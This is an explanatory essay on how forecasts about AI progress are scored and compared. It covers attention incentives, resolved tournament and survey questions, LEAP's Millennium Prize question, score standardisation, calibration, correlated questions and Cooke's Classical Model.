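Most people who publish AI scenarios are not in a contest. Murphy and colleagues complain that public debate about AI consists of bold claims that rarely become checkable forecasts. A simple model shows how strongly attention can distort even a forecast that someone scores.

Suppose a commentator believes rapid progress has a probability $q$ and publishes $p$. The commentator wants a low squared error but also enjoys the attention that comes with a higher $p$. If $b$ is the value of that attention, in the same units as the score, the commentator minimises $(p-q)^2-bp$, and the best choice is

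$$p=q+\frac b2.$$

With $b=0.2$, a forecaster who believes the probability is 14% will publish 24%. Making the score count five times as much would cut the exaggeration from ten percentage points to two.

Fear of standing out has the opposite effect. If a commentator's discomfort grows with the squared distance from what colleagues say, and matters as much to them as the score, their best choice is to publish a probability halfway between their own and their colleagues'. Someone who believes 40% in an office where everyone else says 14% will publish 27%.

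A forecaster who calls rapid progress "a real possibility" gets some attention without risking a bad score, because nobody can score that phrase. Such vague wording is most tempting when a bad score would hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a good one would help it. LEAP reduces this temptation for its panelists with a rule that answering a question never lowers anyone's chance of a prize.

Delay makes the score matter less to the forecaster. Someone who answered LEAP's scenario question in the summer of 2025 will wait about five and a half years to be scored. If they would want 10% more for each year of waiting, a $100 reward at the end of 2030 was worth $59 to them when they answered. This wouldn't change their best report if the score were their only reward. But they get attention immediately, so the delay gives attention more weight relative to the score, and the published figure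 in the example above rises from 24% to 31%.

A harder problem arises if the money is worth less in some futures than in others. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 14% chance and thinks that money will matter only half as much if it happens, perhaps because everyone will be rich. Under squared error, their best report is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.14}{0.5\times0.14+0.86}=7.5\%.$$

A forecaster killed by a catastrophe cannot use a payment for having predicted it, so they maximize their expected reward by reporting a 0% probability. Awarding the prize by lottery does not help, because the prize would be worthless too.

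Organisers can reduce both problems by asking questions that resolve within a year or two. With reciprocal scoring, they can also pay forecasters as soon as the other team has answered, before anyone knows which scenario they are in, but this rewards forecasters for accurately predicting that team's forecast.

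## Comparing forecasters across many AI questions

We already know the outcomes of some AI forecasts, so we can use them to compare forecasters. Most of these forecasts cover the same few years of fast progress, which limits how much we can learn from them.

### Forecasts that have come due

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical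 Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The last two rows of the table score each probability as a yes-or-no forecast, and lower scores are better.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average squared error | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Average logarithmic score | 1.55 | 2.60 |

The experts gave the higher probability on all four questions, so they would rank first under any sensible score.

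Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The two groups scored similarly partly because the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

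The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents gave a central estimate for each of seven quantities and could add an 80% range.

| | Latest figure | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
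|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
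| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(The OSWorld outcome was 66.3% when Epoch AI first published the review. The later correction doubled the median forecaster's error, and the share of ranges may still reflect the older figure.)

The median forecaster predicted most benchmarks well, but greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had also been much too pessimistic about revenue, and somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

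The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI raised three of them and dropped the fourth area, so that question never resolved. The median forecasts for the three increases were 60%, 30% and 65%, which gave an average squared error of 0.26 and an average logarithmic score of 0.72. Someone who said 50% each time would have done slightly better on both, with 0.25 and 0.69.

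Rescoring can also change which forecast wins. On SWE-Bench Verified, the outcome was 80.9%. The median forecast of 88% missed by 7.1 points, and a forecast of no change from 71.7% would have missed by 9.2. But the no-change forecast wins if the organiser instead uses a logarithmic scale to score the share of tasks that AI still fails. That share was 19.1%, so the median forecast, which implied 12%, was too low by a factor of 1.59, while the no-change forecast, which implied 28.3%, was too high by a factor of 1.48.

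A 2016 survey asked AI researchers for the years by which various milestones had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Their answers later scored an average squared error of 0.21. The error would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to come sooner by the same factor. So their forecasts had no obvious bias toward dates that were too early or too late, unlike those of the tournament's participants six years later.

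#### The Riemann hypothesis and the resolution criteria

In 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each solution. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

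On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI had already published a computer-checkable proof on another of the problems, the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

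LEAP's question still isn't settled. It resolves as yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that humans found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI.

The Clay Institute considers the proof historic but won't pay the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the prize also requires publication in a refereed journal or similar, followed by a wait of at least two years. LEAP's criteria mention a report, not a prize. The first date could resolve as yes if a report is enough, but it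 must resolve as no if the organisers wait for the prize.

A quarter of the experts gave 3% or less for 2027, 10% or less for 2030 and about 30% or less for 2040. Another quarter gave at least 20%, 50% and 81% for the same years. The table shows the total squared error over the three dates for two imaginary forecasters, one who gave the lower set of figures and one who gave the higher set.

| Resolution for 2027, 2030 and 2040 | Cautious (3%, 10%, 30%) | Bold (20%, 50%, 81%) |
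|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| No, yes, yes | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| No, no, no | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The bold forecaster wins on either reading of the criteria. The cautious one wins only if the mathematicians decide that Claude's part didn't count and no other AI solution qualifies by 2040.

Some panelists gave low probabilities for the early dates because they thought AI couldn't do this kind of mathematics, and others because of the two-year wait. If the first date resolves as no, both groups will get the same good score on that question, although the first group was badly wrong about AI.

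### Putting questions on one scale

Murphy and colleagues plan to make scores from different questions comparable by subtracting each question's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, often after trimming extreme values. Subtracting the mean removes differences in difficulty, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in units.

Subtracting is safe if the mean comes from the other forecasters. Dividing by the spread of the scores can reward misreporting, because the spread depends on the outcome. Suppose half of the other forecasters give a law a 5% chance of passing and half give it 15%. If it fails, their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it passes, the errors are 0.9025 and 0.7225, with a standard deviation of 0.09. After the division, an error counts one-ninth as much if the law passes. A forecaster who believes $q$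 therefore does best by reporting

$$p=\frac{q/0.09}{q/0.09+(1-q)/0.01}.$$

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 1.2%. LEAP's final formula may avoid this problem. One fix is to use the same divisor whichever way the question resolves. For example, the organiser could average the two standard deviations, weighted by the others' average forecast. If that forecast is 10%, the divisor is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.018.

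For quantities, the organiser can divide each pinball loss by the width of the panel's typical range, which is known before the outcome. In the earlier LEAP examples, the losses were 276 for AI investment and 27.75 for work hours. The median experts' ranges were $225 billion and 19 points wide, so the scaled losses are 1.2 and 1.5. If the width came from the forecaster's own range, they could improve their score by widening it.

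Small panels have another problem if each forecaster's own score is included in the mean and standard deviation. With ten forecasters, no standardised score can be worse than 2.85, because a very bad score also inflates the standard deviation. Beyond some point, a bigger mistake barely worsens the forecaster's standardised score.

#### What to compare with

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a baseline that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but not that it beat the trend baseline.

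In the 2025 survey, by contrast, the median forecast beat a forecast of no change on six of the seven quantities. A no-change forecast is easier to beat on AI benchmarks in a year of fast progress than on rare events, so a forecaster's record against a baseline depends on the mix of questions.

Whether forecasters beat a trend baseline also depends on the baseline's data. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year. Tripling the survey's printed figure of $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, which is further from the outcome of $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion. But the printed figure included an estimate for OpenAI from August 2024. Tripling the December total of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the outcome than the median forecast. Organisers should therefore publish the baseline's number as well as its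 rule when they open the question.

The 2016 researchers' squared error of 0.21 is slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It is much better than the 0.31 that randomised answers scored in a simulation, or the 0.36 expected from picking 10%, 50% or 90% at random. Answering 50% every time is the fairest baseline, since anyone can do it.

Averaging the ratio of each error to the baseline's error is improper, and it can also give a misleading result. For the seven quantities in the 2025 survey, the ratios are 0.06, 0.77, 0.43, 0.26, 0.04, 0.56 and 7.9. Their average is 1.4, which suggests that the forecasters did worse than a forecast of no change, but almost all of the total comes from one question about public concern.

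#### Questions that people skip

In the 2025 survey, 380 people forecast RE-Bench but only 317 forecast revenue. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* makes every question in the follow-up survey optional. If the organiser averages raw scores, people can rank higher by answering only easy questions.

Suppose the typical squared error is 0.05 on five easy questions and 0.40 on five hard ones. One forecaster answers only the easy questions and averages 0.06. Another answers all ten and averages 0.04 on the easy ones and 0.35 on the hard ones, or 0.195 overall. The first has the better raw average despite doing worse than typical on the questions they answered. If the organiser subtracts the typical error from each answer's error and scores skipped questions as zero, the totals are +0.05 and −0.30, and the second forecaster wins with the lower total.

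Scoring a skipped question as zero treats the person who skipped it as an average forecaster, so people who expect to do worse than average will skip. LEAP promises that answering never lowers anyone's chance of a prize, so it can't count negative totals against forecasters. A separate lottery for each question could keep that promise, because even a bad answer would earn a small chance of winning. The simplest way to compare just two people is to use only the questions both answered.

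### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Their forecasts are sharper when the ranges are narrower or the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful, so it helps to split the score into calibration and sharpness.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten AI laws an 80% chance of passing and another ten a 20% chance. Six of the first ten pass and two of the second ten, so 40% pass overall. The average squared error is 0.22, which has these parts:

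$$0.22=\underbrace{0.24}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{0.04}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{0.02}_{\text{miscalibration}}.$$

The uncertainty is the error from saying 40% every time, 0.4 × 0.6. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster sorted the laws into groups with different pass rates, and is the average squared distance of those pass rates (60% and 20%) from 40%. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the groups' pass rates, (0.2² + 0²)/2. A rival who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores worse, at 0.24. If the first forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, they would have scored 0.20.

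Allen and colleagues split the interval score in the same way. Uncertainty is the score from using the best single range for every question. Discrimination is the improvement from adjusting that range to each question using the information in the forecaster's ranges. Miscalibration is the loss from using the forecaster's ranges as stated instead of the adjusted ones. The paper estimates the adjustment with a regression that assumes only that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes. Doing this reliably takes far more outcomes than any AI survey has so far.

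Miscalibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that correcting the probabilities of forecasting bots with a fitted curve improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. In another system, a similar correction improved the score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. This kind of correction can't improve discrimination, because a curve that lowers one 80% forecast to 70% lowers them all, including any that should have stayed at 80%.

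### One pace of progress, many questions

One new training method can raise AI scores in mathematics, programming and hacking at the same time, so ten AI benchmarks are not ten independent tests of a forecaster.

Suppose a comparison has $n$ questions, and the differences between two forecasters' scores have the same variance on each question and a correlation of $r$ between any two. The average difference is then as uncertain as if there had been only

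$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent questions.

| Questions | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, 30 questions are worth about two. The effective number can never exceed $1/r$, so asking 200 questions barely helps.

Such a correlation could arise if fast and slow years are equally likely, and an AI system has an 80% chance of passing each of 30 thresholds in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow one. Suppose an optimist forecasts 70% for every threshold and a pessimist forecasts 30%. The optimist will almost certainly score better in a fast year and the pessimist in a slow one, although neither is the better forecaster. The correlation between any two questions is 0.36, so the 30 questions provide about as much information as 2.6 independent ones.

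The correlation that matters when comparing two forecasters is between the differences in their scores on each question. If they agree about the pace of progress, a surprisingly fast year hurts both, and most of the effect cancels out in the differences. Their questions may then provide quite a lot of information about who judges the details better. A large set of benchmark questions is least informative when comparing optimists with pessimists, because a surprise about the pace of progress shifts many of the differences in the same direction.

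For example, if we multiply the probabilities each group gave to the tournament's four AI results, the results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, though, the four questions count as 1.6 independent ones, and a rough correction reduces the ratio to about 5.

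For the same reason, the coverage of the 2025 survey's ranges is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the respondents' 906 valid 80% ranges, 77.5% contained the outcome. The margin of error would be under 3 points if the ranges were independent, but they were for only seven outcomes, and a surprising outcome, such as revenue, fell outside many ranges at once. Treating each question as one observation gives an average of 77% with a margin of about 10 points. That margin is still too small, because the seven outcomes weren't independent of one another either.

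Organisers can get more evidence by running the survey over several years and choosing questions that depend on different things, such as court rulings, accidents, electricity prices and public opinion. LEAP's three dates for a Millennium Prize Problem are mostly one question. Organisers can also remove the effect of the pace of AI progress from some questions by asking for a revenue forecast at each of several benchmark scores, then scoring only the forecast for the benchmark score that AI actually reaches.

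### Honest uncertainty in a ranking

The basic way to compare two forecasters is to take the difference between their scores on each question and test whether the average difference is clearly different from zero. The usual version, the Diebold–Mariano test, allows for correlation between neighbouring periods, which a plain average of questions does not account for.

A p-value can also be based on the wrong sample for the question. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group forecast benchmark results slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). That test treats the hundreds of forecasters as the sample. For predicting which group will forecast better next year, the relevant sample is five benchmarks from one year, so even a tiny p-value would not have been much help.

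In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) recommend publishing a confidence interval for the percentage improvement over a benchmark. They calculate it with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs of consecutive periods from the record, with replacement, and recalculates the improvement each time. Keeping each run intact preserves the correlation within it. For AI questions, the natural block is all the questions that resolve in the same year, or all those that depend on the same driver.

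They also deal with making many comparisons at once. In one of their examples, a model of the US economy whose parameters change over time improved on one with fixed parameters by 15% at the shortest horizon, and by less at longer ones. Allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the interval. Requiring the intervals to hold for all horizons together widened them further, and the improvement was then significant only up to the third quarter. In simulations, their intervals were still somewhat too narrow when the correlation was strong, so for data over time they prefer the more conservative of their two methods, based on the Bonferroni correction.

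That correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. If all 339 LEAP experts were equally skilled, testing each against the average at the 5% level would flag about 17 of them by chance. The corrected threshold would be 0.015% for each test.

With very few blocks, counting how many each forecaster wins is less misleading than any of these methods. If two forecasters are equally good, the chance that the same one wins all five independent blocks is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. For six blocks, it is 3%. If each block is a year, even a perfect record would take about six years to pass the usual 5% test.

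A good short-run record may also be a poor guide to the long run. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and participants' estimates of the risks by 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Cooke's test of experts

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024), a paper from Roger Cooke's school of expert judgment, distinguishes rewarding honesty from rewarding quality. Any proper score rewards honesty, but quality matters more to an organiser who has to decide whose forecasts to rely on.

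In Cooke's method, called the Classical Model, experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the questions of interest and also for some "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Each seed outcome falls into one of four bins: below the 5% quantile, between 5% and 50%, between 50% and 95%, or above 95%. A calibrated expert should see 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of outcomes in these bins. If the actual shares are $s_i$ and the expected ones $e_i$, the organiser calculates

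$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{e_i}$$

for $N$ seed questions. The expert's statistical accuracy is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large. Higher is better. Here are three experts with ten seed questions each:

| | Below 5% | 5–50% | 50–95% | Above 95% | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-spread outcomes | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
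| Ranges too narrow | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Medians too low | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.003 |

The third expert's 90% ranges contain nine outcomes out of ten, so a plain coverage check would rank this expert first of the three. Cooke's test also detects that every outcome was above the expert's median, which is the pattern expected from a forecaster who always underestimates AI progress.

The method also measures information, which is how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over a range that covers every expert's quantiles. If that range is 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 30 and 40 score 1.16, and quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 score 0.04. An expert's weight in the combined forecast is accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. Accuracy varies far more than information does, so it usually decides the weights. If the well-spread expert gave the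 wide quantiles and the expert with too-narrow ranges gave the tight ones, the well-spread expert would have about 15 times the weight even without a cut-off.

Nane and Cooke tested a unit-free version of the continuous ranked probability score on 6,761 expert forecasts with known true values. They found it more forgiving than the Classical Model because it is insensitive to location bias, probably because the score is symmetric. If it uses only the outcome's position $u$ in the expert's own distribution, it equals $\tfrac13-u(1-u)$, which is the same at the 25% point as at the 75% point. An expert whose outcomes always land at the 75% point then scores the same as one whose outcomes alternate between the two.

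*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compares five measures on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies that used Cooke's method. Weighting experts by their performance scored better than weighting them equally on every measure except the continuous ranked probability score.

Both findings, however, are based on statistical accuracy, which Cooke's weights reward, so they don't show whether the weighted forecasts also come closer to the truth. Nane and Cooke found only a weak relationship between statistical accuracy and percentage error. They also found that scores varied more between questions than between experts, which is a reason to be cautious about ranking experts.

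The average of a proper score reflects both discrimination and miscalibration, so over enough questions it separates good forecasters from bad ones. Pinball loss in ordinary units also penalises an expert whose medians are always too low. Cooke's objection is strongest when there are few seed questions and their units are very different.

Statistical accuracy also depends on the number of questions. The well-spread expert has a few too many outcomes in the tails, and scores 0.83 on ten questions. With the same shares of outcomes in each range on 100 questions, the score falls to 0.03, below a cut-off of 0.05. The expert is no worse, but the test is better at detecting a small fault when there are more questions.

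The biggest difficulty for AI is that the test assumes the seed questions are independent. Suppose an expert is well calibrated over many years, but the organiser takes all ten seeds from benchmark results in one unusually fast year. Nine outcomes might fall between the expert's median and 95% quantile and one above the 95% quantile, as in the last row of the table. The expert would score 0.003 and get no weight, and the weight would go to whoever had expected a fast year. Using seeds from several years, and from laws and incidents as well as benchmarks, would make this less likely.
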